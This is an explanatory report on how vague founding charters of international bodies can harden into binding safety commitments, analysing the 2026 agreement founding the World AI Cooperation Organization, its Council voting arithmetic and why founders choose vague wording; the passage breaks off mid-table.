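# Vague Founding Charters in International Technology Bodies: When They Lead to Binding Safety Commitments

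## What is a founding charter, and what makes one vague?

A founding charter is the treaty, or sometimes the looser text, by which states create an international body and settle its aims, organs and powers. Some charters contain detailed duties from the start. Many others are vague and commit members to little beyond cooperating, consulting and meeting again. The newest of these is the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which governments signed in Shanghai in July 2026. A binding safety commitment is a legal duty to do, or refrain from doing, a stated thing in order to prevent harm, worded precisely enough for others to recognise a breach. Some bodies with vague charters have acquired such duties, while others have met for decades and produced only declarations.

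### Treaties and other texts

Most founding charters are treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called, and the same rules cover treaties that create international organisations. In the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, "charter" is a term for especially solemn instruments, such as the UN Charter of 1945, but a title normally has no decisive legal effect. For example, the 1984 "joint declaration" between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations.

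Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, by the chair of its drafting committee (Fife, 2026), describes them as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. According to Fife, a clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show the intention. Such a clause may not be enough if, for example, the text also provides for settling legal disputes. A text can also be partly binding. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova) mentions two codes of conduct that are expressly non-binding except for a single provision in each.

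Lawyers call principles, guidelines and declarations of this sort soft law. They can still matter in court and in diplomacy. According to Santalova, members of the Commission pointed out that such texts can help interpret a treaty, contribute to customary law or serve as a step towards a treaty.

The reverse case, a legally binding treaty that imposes no real duty, matters more for founding charters. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a report for the Organization of American States, rejected Colombia's suggestion that treaties by definition create legal obligations. States may use a treaty simply to set up an organisation, or to permit conduct without requiring it.

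A treaty also takes effect in stages, which news reports often confuse. Where the text provides for ratification, signing shows that a state is willing to proceed and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not yet bind it to the treaty. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of what states have promised. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and the time before it lets a government win approval at home and pass any necessary laws. Entry into force is the date on which the treaty takes legal effect, usually after a fixed number of states have consented. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a survey of AI governance texts, eighteen countries and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's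 framework convention on AI, but as of March 2026 it was not yet binding.

### Organs and votes

An international body acts through its organs. Annoni (2018), in teaching notes on international organisations, distinguishes a plenary body, in which every member has a seat and which often sets common standards; an executive body, often called a council, which has fewer members and can meet at short notice; and a secretariat, the independent staff who run the organisation from day to day. A charter may give any of these organs, or none of them, the power to adopt rules.

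The way an organ makes decisions matters as much as its powers. Under majority voting, a proposal can pass despite some states' objections. Consensus differs from both majority voting and unanimity. Payton's *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (2010) explains that World Trade Organization members reach consensus when nobody present formally objects, so silence counts as assent. In environmental treaty meetings, the chair typically asks whether there is consensus, waits, and announces "It is so decided", according to InforMEA, a UN information portal on those treaties.

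International bodies often do not follow their written voting rules. The trade organisation's official rule is a simple majority with one vote per member, but its members hardly ever use it. About three-quarters of UN General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, although the UN Charter does not provide for this. Payton argues that the states that press for consensus are those that expect to be outvoted, whether or not they are major powers. Where consensus is the working rule, the member with the most to lose from a new safety duty can block it by objecting.

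### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "non-binding" are too coarse to describe most charters. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard finer scale, which measures how legalised an arrangement is by its obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, so that others can bring legal claims over a breach. Precision is the degree to which the wording unambiguously defines what states must, may or may not do. Delegation is the degree to which states have authorised third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or the organisation's own staff, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make more rules.

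Each measure ranges from weak to strong independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories deliberately denied it legal force. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three measures.

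Abbott and colleagues deliberately left two things out of the definition. The first is how much a rule demands, since a declaration and a treaty can have identical content. The second is whether states comply, because including compliance in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether law improves it. A rule can therefore score high on all three measures even if it demands little and states ignore it.

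The measures also interact. An imprecise rule in domestic law, such as the American ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade", becomes precise over the years as courts apply it. International bodies seldom have such courts, so the states that a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves, and tend to do so in their own favour. Where an organ has the power to interpret the charter, general wording instead widens that organ's authority. For this reason, American negotiators at the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, who wanted to avoid a broad grant of power, asked for clear and specific definitions of every crime.

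### Four things that people call vague

Critics call a charter vague for at least four different reasons, and only two of them concern vagueness proper.

The plainest kind of vagueness is imprecise wording. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, and the parties to a labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement undertake to provide for "high labor standards". It is hard to tell when a state has failed to do either. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) notes that negotiators also soften text by adding options and caveats. Hollis gives an example that is common in charters, where "shall" is binding but "shall work towards" may not be.

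Silence differs from vagueness, because a charter can be exact in everything it covers and still contain nothing on inspections, penalties or later rules. Koremenos (2014) notes that states left punishment out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but spelled it out in great detail in the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s and after, and argues that such gaps can be deliberate. A missing clause therefore does not mean that the drafters overlooked the subject, or that a state can break the rules without consequences.

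A non-binding document creates no legal obligation, but it can still be precisely worded, and this happens more often than one might expect. Agenda 21, the long environmental programme that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, has no legal force but is very detailed. There is some evidence that such detail matters. Linos concludes that firmly specified standards can change what states do even when the agreement is non-binding, whereas weakly worded recommendations on disputed points may achieve nothing or even lead governments to put their effort elsewhere.

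Finally, a charter can be narrow in scope without being vague. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests, and that limit was clear. Similarly, a charter that confines an AI body to training courses and research exchange may be precise and binding but still irrelevant to dangerous systems.

A charter is vague if its duties are imprecise or if it leaves the important rules for later. Its legal status and scope need to be noted separately, because whether a charter is vague does not determine whether it is binding.

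### Two clauses, graded

Two invented clauses show how the measures work: "members shall cooperate to promote safe AI" and "members shall report a serious incident within 24 hours". Suppose both are in a treaty that is in force but provides for no court or inspectors.

Both are binding in form. The cooperation clause scores at the bottom for precision because no one can determine whether a member has complied. A government that sends one official to one workshop has arguably cooperated. Wording this loose also weakens the obligation. The US State Department's manual treats very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, as a frequent sign that the parties did not mean to be legally bound.

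The reporting clause is much more precise because it includes a number, but drafters would still need to define "serious", name the recipient of the report, and settle whether the time limit runs from the incident or from its discovery. They would also have to decide whether a state is accountable for an incident at a private company on its territory. Until then, the clause leaves substantial but limited room for interpretation, which puts it one step below the top of the scale.

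A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues note that people who normally drive at 50 miles an hour may slow down more for "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Similarly, a government that would have called immediately could take the 24-hour rule as permission to wait until the next morning.

The same clauses get different grades in other settings. The comparisons in the last column come from Abbott and colleagues, who sort arrangements into eight types by rating each measure high or low.

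| Clause and setting | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Comparable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation clause in a treaty | High in form, weak in wording | Low | Low | 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Cooperation clause in a treaty whose council can issue binding rules and whose court applies them | High | Low at first | High | Early European competition law |
| Reporting clause in a treaty | High | Fairly high | Low | 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
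| Reporting clause in a declaration | Low | Fairly high | Low | Helsinki Final Act |

The second row matters most for a vague charter. The founders of the European Economic Community wrote competition rules that were mostly quite imprecise, and the courts and the Community's institutions turned them into a rich body of law. A vague clause that a strong institution can apply may end up more demanding than an exact clause that nobody has authority to apply.

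### Hardening and signalling

Hardening is the change over time from general aims to precise duties that bind members and that somebody checks. In the textbook case, the ozone agreements, states adopted a binding but loosely worded convention in 1985, a protocol with detailed limits two years later, and then a procedure for reviewing how they carried out those limits. Hardening is not automatic. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether legalisation tends to grow, and they cite the whaling regime, where it stayed roughly level, and the shift from fixed to floating exchange rates, where it fell.

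Signalling means joining or founding a body mainly to show others a position or an alignment, without taking on duties. The G20's text on AI, which *What Does AI Success Look Like?* treats as a political commitment with no direct legal obligation, is close to a pure example. Motives are hard to observe and may differ between members, so it is safer to classify bodies by results. A body has hardened if its members now owe a precise legal duty that they did not owe at the start, and if someone other than the member concerned checks compliance. New members, a larger budget, a permanent headquarters and a yearly declaration do not count as hardening. A body that has produced only these after ample time counts as signalling, whatever its founders intended. A body that is only a few months old should be recorded as "too early".

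### Five questions

Kassab and Zaki (2020) scored environmental agreements in a similar way in *Agree to Disagree?*. They rated vagueness on six criteria, including numerical targets, reporting and review, and sanctions, and found that countries which ratified vague agreements had higher carbon dioxide emissions. The causation may run either way, since governments with no plan to cut emissions have reason to prefer a vague text. A single score also doesn't show which part is missing. Five separate questions do, and they can be asked of any body at its founding and again years later.

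1. Is there a duty? The verb is the place to start, then whatever qualifies it. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances, and that is a duty to try.

2. Is it precise? The test is whether two fair-minded readers with the same facts would agree that a member had broken the rule.

3. Can an organ add rules? What counts is which organ has the power, by what vote it acts, and whether a member can opt out. At the strong end an organ issues binding regulations. In the middle it drafts conventions that each state may ratify or ignore, and at the weak end it hosts negotiations.

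4. Who checks? It may be a court, an arbitrator, a secretariat with access to information, the other members, or nobody. A member's report on itself is a weak check unless someone can question it.

5. What does a defaulter lose? International lenders have the most leverage here, because they can withhold money. Other organisations can deny technical help or a seat in meetings, and publicity alone costs something to a state that wants others to trust it. The exit terms belong under this question too. Most arms control treaties allow a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party is the sole judge of that.

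## What does the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization require of its members?

The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) most clearly requires members to pay an annual contribution and to give at least a year's notice before leaving. Its provisions on artificial intelligence set out shared purposes and list activities for the organisation. The agreement also creates a Council that can make decisions by a two-thirds vote, so members' later obligations will depend largely on the extent of the Council's powers.

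### From proposal to ratification

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the body on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World AI Conference, a yearly gathering in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan, published in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a possible public good that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts thirteen points in the plan, including safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The plan names the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing AI. Its safety proposals include risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats and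 preparing for emergencies. The plan has no legal force, but it shows that Chinese officials were already considering the usual parts of a safety regime a year before the signing.

Early statements also suggested that the organization would write some kind of rules. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping raised the proposal with Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, and China was stepping up its preparations by June 2026.

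Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37, and by 9 November China counted 38 founding members.

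SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes the eight latecomers as having "acceded". Accession is a way of consenting to be bound in a single step, so if eight states had acceded in July, the agreement would already have had more than enough consents to enter into force. The ministry's account, in which they signed, fits better with China's later statement that it was the first to ratify.

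SESEC lists 16 of the 37 founding members in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The founding members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. China, the host, is therefore the only founding member whose companies build models close to the best in the world, so a strict rule on such models would for now affect almost only China.

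China's legislature acted first, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, which appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia followed on 18 November, when its government published a decree accepting the agreement. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification, but a state's consent normally counts only once it has given notice. Russia still had to do this, and the decree instructs its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

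The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China and Russia have ratified it, so it needs one more, which news agencies had not widely reported by early December 2026. China calls signatories "founding members", but most of them have not yet consented to be bound. Until they do, their only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and WAICO's purposes are so broad that it is hard to think of an act that would defeat them.

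### Purposes and functions

According to an article-by-article review of the main provisions by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes: to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all; to expand international cooperation and build an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development; to narrow the gap in access to AI technologies and services; and to address risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI.

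Article 3 turns these purposes into six functions:

- matching supply and demand among members, so that a government looking for a system or a service can find a provider;
- cooperating on capacity building, which in practice means training officials and engineers and improving access to equipment;
- aligning and coordinating AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, building policy consensus, promoting interoperability and sharing good practice;
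- cooperating on science and technology and encouraging an open-source ecosystem;
- promoting global AI governance that converges with the process at the UN;
- cooperating with other international organisations.

Magliveras notes that the functions overlap with the purposes. Each function describes work for the organisation, and none obliges a member to do anything at home. If a government never aligned any standards with its neighbours, it would be hard to show that it had broken a rule.

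The third function comes closest to safety regulation, since "governance rules" could include rules on testing or dangerous capabilities. But the verbs "align" and "coordinate" presuppose rules that members already have. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, similarly lists harmonising technical standards among the functions. Technical standards may cover safety, but they may equally cover other matters, such as file formats.

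Article 3 also limits WAICO's work to civilian AI, which Article 2 does not. This excludes autonomous weapons and military cyber operations. The limit will be harder to apply to general-purpose models, since the same system can draft a tax letter and look for weaknesses in another country's power grid. It does not oblige members to keep their own AI civilian.

China presented a set of guiding principles alongside the agreement. The chair's statement from the July conference, reproduced in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, lists the UN Charter, respect for national sovereignty, the diversity of civilisations, and equality. Respect for sovereignty is a common phrase in such documents, but a member could cite it against any later proposal for outside inspectors.

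### Organs, money, entry and exit

Article 5 creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council, which makes the decisions, meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not define the chair's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups and, according to SESEC, can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer.

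Article 9, on finances, is the most detailed clause Magliveras describes. The Council sets each member's annual contribution on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The union has ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of the postal model hard to explain.

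Besides members' contributions, WAICO may accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside money, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. These safeguards will matter if WAICO ever sets standards for the companies that help fund it. They are also rather weak, because Magliveras describes no independent auditor or ethics body that would judge whether a gift has distorted those purposes.

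Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. The Council approves applications, but an applicant does not need an AI law, a regulator or any record on safety. The lack of criteria follows from the wish for a large membership, but it gives the organisation less leverage, because a government is usually most willing to change its laws when it wants something. An entry requirement is one of the simplest forms of conditionality, which means making money, technology or access depend on meeting stated requirements.

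Under Article 17, a member may leave by giving written notice at least one year before the departure date it chooses. Leaving does not cancel obligations that arose under the agreement, such as unpaid contributions.

### The arithmetic of a Council vote

Article 7 sets the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, at two-thirds of all member states. The Council decides by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

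The minimum number of votes needed for a decision depends on how many states have ratified. Suppose first that all 29 original signatories are members. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a decision needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65 per cent of 20. Thirteen would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because the usual UN practice is to count an abstaining state as present but not voting, and 13 out of 19 is more than two-thirds.

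| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes | Votes against that block a decision at full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With 38 members, as few as 18 states, slightly under half, could take a decision for the whole organisation. If every member attends, a decision needs 26 votes, so 13 members could block it by voting against it. They could also block it by staying away, since the remaining 25 would be one short of a quorum.

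Magliveras is most concerned about the earliest stage. With three members, the quorum is two, and he warns that decisions could pass with a single vote in favour. This can happen only if everyone else present abstains. If two members attend and both vote, a single vote in favour is 50 per cent and the proposal fails. If all three attend and vote, two votes in favour are enough to pass it.

If the agreement entered into force with only China, Russia and a third state, any two of them could still outvote the other. The Council would then have to decide matters including its rules of procedure, the financial regulations, the scale of contributions and the first applications from states that had not signed. A signatory that cares about any of these has a reason to ratify early. Magliveras also points out that if few other states join, the organisation would be close to a bilateral arrangement,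 despite its title as a world organisation.

If the Council follows the practice of other international bodies, it may never vote. The two-thirds fallback still affects bargaining, because a lone objector knows that the others could eventually outvote it.

### Could the Council make binding rules?

In discussing WAICO's relationship with the UN, Magliveras suggests that the organisation might produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" on AI without a new treaty. If so, the agreement would require much more of members than it first appears to, since they would have consented in advance to rules they had not yet seen.

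This reading has some merit. The Council is the decision-making body, it can decide over a minority's objection, and its field includes "governance rules". If the members adopted a rule, called it binding and acted accordingly for several years, few outside lawyers would object that the original text was too weak to support it.

The text as Magliveras describes it, however, suggests that WAICO's decisions do not bind its members. An international organisation has only the powers that its members gave it, expressly or by necessary implication. States that want an organ's decisions to bind them usually say so in the treaty. In Article 25 of the UN Charter, for instance, members agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council. Magliveras cites no comparable clause for WAICO. A two-thirds voting rule does not prove that decisions are binding either, since the UN General Assembly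 adopts recommendations by the same majority.

The Council also has to decide on budgets, admissions, staff and subsidiary bodies, and these decisions bind members in their dealings with the organisation. They are enough to explain why the agreement has a voting rule, so the rule is weak evidence that the Council can govern what members do with AI domestically.

China's position is another reason for doubt. Every member appears to have one vote, so China could lose a vote on a rule about frontier models that applied to its companies and few others. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and stresses sovereignty, so it seems unlikely to have accepted that risk without addressing it in the text.

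The more plausible reading is that the Council can adopt guidelines, which would be soft law. On that reading, a binding safety rule would need an amendment, a separate treaty or the members' clear acceptance of a wider power. A member could also leave on a year's notice, which limits how far a majority could push any of these measures. The power to create subsidiary bodies may be more useful in the short run. A working group on testing or incident reports would need only a Council decision, and its drafts could later become the text of a firmer commitment.

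### The five questions, and what the agreement omits on safety

The agreement requires members to contribute to the budget and respect the terms of withdrawal. Magliveras identifies no duty concerning the development, testing or use of AI.

The agreement is precise about the organisation but vague about AI. All its numbers (two-thirds, three ratifications, one year) concern procedure. Two fair-minded readers could look at the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". The organisation could make the phrase more precise by adopting definitions, which is ordinary work for a technical committee.

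One of the organization's organs can add guidelines, and perhaps more, but nobody checks whether members comply. The Secretariat's task is to carry out Council decisions, and Magliveras mentions no court, reporting cycle or review by other members. He also mentions no suspension of voting rights or services for members that default, even those that stop paying.

The articles that Magliveras covers contain no equivalent of the invented clause on reporting a serious incident within 24 hours, nor a weaker version with a longer time limit. No one gains the right to inspect a data centre, examine a model or see a company's test results. Members may align technical standards, but they do not commit to meeting any, and no minimum standard applies until they agree on one. There are no penalties because members have no safety obligations to breach.

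Magliveras stresses that private companies do most AI development. A treaty between states affects those companies only if the states commit to regulating them, and WAICO's members have made no such commitment. Even a much stricter agreement would need one before it could affect how a company trains or releases a model.

Judged by obligation, precision and delegation, WAICO's charter is binding in form, but it is imprecise on everything to do with AI and delegates little authority. Its Council could increase both precision and delegation. The charter is therefore vague both in its aims and in what it leaves for later. As of early December 2026, the agreement was not yet known to be in force, so it is too early to judge whether it will lead to binding safety commitments.

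### What the body is for

The text settles so little that observers have had to infer the organisation's purpose from China's wider policy. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a set of expert comments from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia. In it, Veronika Blablová thinks it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a norm-setting body. To Blablová, it looks mostly like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and its vagueness fits the way China has announced other recent initiatives.

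The benefits on offer support this reading. At the July conference Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups, and help for 30 countries in adopting a weather-warning system, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative*. The Ukrainian service is not neutral about a body that Russia helped to found, but Blablová and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describe much the same package. China made these promises itself, and the agreement does not oblige the organisation to fulfil them.

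The same is true of open models, which are a large part of the attraction. Chinese developers publish the weights (the trained numerical values) of many of their systems, which lets others run and modify them. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download these models. If China restricted downloads, the strongest provision members could cite would be the function of "encouraging" an open-source ecosystem.

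Blablová expects norms to spread more through this supply of technology than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also adopts the developer's safety choices, which could make those services more or less safe. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones, and Blablová suggests that WAICO could do some good by encouraging stricter testing. This would be an improvement, but not a binding safety commitment.

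Basu, writing two months before the signing, saw the UN as the main target. Basu expected China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus among its members and then coordinate their positions in the UN talks on AI that were taking shape. WAICO's function of converging with the UN process is consistent with this. On this reading, any binding rules would come from outside WAICO, and its members would supply the votes.

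Basu also argued that developing countries had not backed the new institutions that China was proposing. The 38 signatures weaken that claim, though perhaps less than they seem to, because signing required very little of those governments and many of them also work with the United States and the European Union on AI. Ratifications and members' votes at the UN will be better evidence of support.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, puts more weight on the norms themselves. Caster argues, also in the CEIAS collection, that WAICO does not need to replace existing forums. It only needs to become a place where China's approach seems normal, so that members then carry that approach into more influential bodies. The approach gives states control over information and technology and leaves less room for human rights law and non-governmental groups. If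 Caster is right, WAICO is unlikely to produce strong external checks, because a norm that protects each government's discretion is hard to reconcile with inspecting governments.

China's account emphasises development. Xi called the organisation a response to "the call of the Global South" and an important milestone in the history of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres told the conference that it was a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed in 2023, and that every nation needed a seat at the table. WAICO is nevertheless an independent body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

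Chinese leaders do talk about safety. In the July speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. Chatham House reports that China wants AI to remain under human control, which it says effectively means control by Communist Party bodies in China. The agreement that 29 governments had signed the day before the speech does not require members to carry out any of these proposals.

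By the autumn, safety had almost dropped out of the official description of WAICO. On 9 November, three days after the ratification vote, a reporter asked the foreign ministry to say more about WAICO. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would work to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, so that all countries could share in the opportunities of AI (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). He also spoke of AI developing "for good" and of fair global governance, and invited more states to join, but did not mention incidents, testing or common safety rules.

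## Why do founders choose vague wording?

WAICO's founding agreement is precise about votes and withdrawal but vague about AI. Its drafters could evidently write precise clauses, so the vague ones were probably deliberate. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) also assumes that states design international bodies deliberately. It argues that states fight over design because it affects outcomes, but accepts that designers sometimes misread their circumstances or make mistakes. Founders have at least five possible motives for vagueness. They may be unsure how the technology will develop, need to hide a disagreement, want many members before they write strict rules, want to send a signal, or expect to fill in the details themselves later. Founders of the same body can have different motives.

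### Uncertainty about the technology

A government that accepts a precise duty on AI has to guess how burdensome the duty will be once the technology has changed. According to Koremenos and colleagues, states that are unsure what will follow from their actions build more flexibility into an agreement, because they are risk-averse and do not want to be locked into a bargain that may turn out badly. Vague wording is an easy way to provide that flexibility, since members can change what they do without amending anything. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) similarly argues that states often choose softer law because it solves a problem better than a strict treaty would, so a vague text may be deliberate rather than a failed attempt at a precise one.

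The main weakness of this explanation is that a rule can be both precise and easy to change. Commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years and must then be renegotiated. Trade agreements contain escape clauses, which let a member suspend a duty during an unexpected shock, such as a surge in steel imports. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but for its first thirty years the parties could change it only unanimously, and since then any party has been able to press for renegotiation under majority rule. Governments also wrote national emission limits into the Kyoto Protocol despite scientific uncertainty. According to Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion*, flexibility is the most important feature of the climate regime to which the protocol belongs.

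Waiting for certainty may make agreement harder. Koremenos and colleagues note that uncertainty about whom a rule will favour can, under some conditions, help states cooperate. One likely reason is that a government has less cause to fight over the details of a rule when it cannot tell whether the rule will favour it. Once it is clear which countries lead in AI and which have fallen behind, every government will know what it would lose under a given rule.

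If uncertainty is the real motive, founders should also try to reduce it. Koremenos and colleagues expect states in this position to gather information together, as members of the International Monetary Fund do with balance-of-payments statistics. For an AI body, that would mean a scientific panel, a duty to share test results or a fixed date for reviewing the text. Magliveras's account of the WAICO agreement includes none of these, although the Council could set up a panel. Founders should also be vague only about what is unknown. Members can each agree to name an official to receive incident reports without predicting what future models will be able to do.

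### Disagreement covered by shared wording

Constructive ambiguity is wording that parties who disagree can each read their own way, which lets them end talks without settling the disagreement. Koremenos and colleagues point out that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. A phrase with two meanings lowers the stakes because neither side has yet had to give up its reading.

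*Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) examines UN Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions and gave weapons inspectors stronger powers, but it left open whether a further breach would entitle states to use force without another vote. Governments on both sides of that question voted in favour. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they relied on the resolution, while other Council members maintained that it had not authorised force. The article's sequel, *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021), examines deliberate contradictions and imprecision in Security Council resolutions on the use of force more generally. Technology policy also has examples, such as "enhanced cooperation" in internet governance.

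The best objection to ambiguity is that it postpones disputes until a time when they can do the parties more harm. Fischhendler's *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (2008) examines how ambiguity helped Israel and Jordan reach a water agreement. In a companion article on how the agreement worked in practice, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), Fischhendler argues that the ambiguity that helps negotiators finish an agreement can become destructive once the parties have to manage the resource together.

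The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan obliges the two states to cooperate in finding another 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year for Jordan, but leaves open where the water will come from and who will pay for it. It also contains no general rule for sharing a shortage. In the drought of 1999 Israel announced that it would deliver less water than Jordan expected, and the two governments had to resolve in a crisis a question they had avoided in the treaty.

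Defenders of ambiguity reply that critics should compare an ambiguous treaty with no treaty, rather than with a clear one. *Against clarity again with some Stebbing*, an essay on a philosophy blog, discusses the work of Pehar, who argues that an ambiguous text serves the interests of all the parties, at least as they see them. The essay describes ambiguity as an important diplomatic tool, even though a stronger or better-informed side can exploit it. This reply is convincing where a clear treaty was not possible. Israel and Jordan did make peace, and their treaty set up a joint water committee where they could discuss their disagreements. The reply is less convincing for duties that members must carry out quickly, because governments that had never agreed on what counts as a "serious" AI incident would discover their disagreement during one.

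The drafting record is the best evidence of whether founders chose vague wording to cover a disagreement. They probably did if early drafts contain a precise clause, two camps object to it for opposite reasons, and the final text has a looser phrase in its place. Conflicting official interpretations soon after the signing also suggest this motive.

### Members first, strict rules later

Founders may also keep duties light so that more states join, intending to tighten the rules once those states are members. Founders who do this assume that strict duties deter states from joining. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that assumption in 1998 but concluded that founders should instead start with a few committed states and admit others as they become more willing to cooperate.

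*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) explains an earlier model with a simplified version in which eleven states pollute the same body of water. State 1 prefers the lowest level of pollution and state 11 the highest. All members must obey a single limit, which they choose by majority vote, so the outcome is the level that the middle member prefers. If all eleven join, the limit is the one that state 6 wants. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is the stricter one that state 3 wants.

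Gilligan objects that the single limit produces this result, and that many treaties do not have one. Under the Montreal Protocol, for instance, the United States, Japan and Canada had different levels of ozone-depleting substances. When the protocol came into force in 1989, its members already accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of these chemicals. Gilligan therefore models a bargain in which one state proposes a separate limit for each member. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a heavy polluter would emit 2.

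| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the heavy polluter | Treaty with all five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
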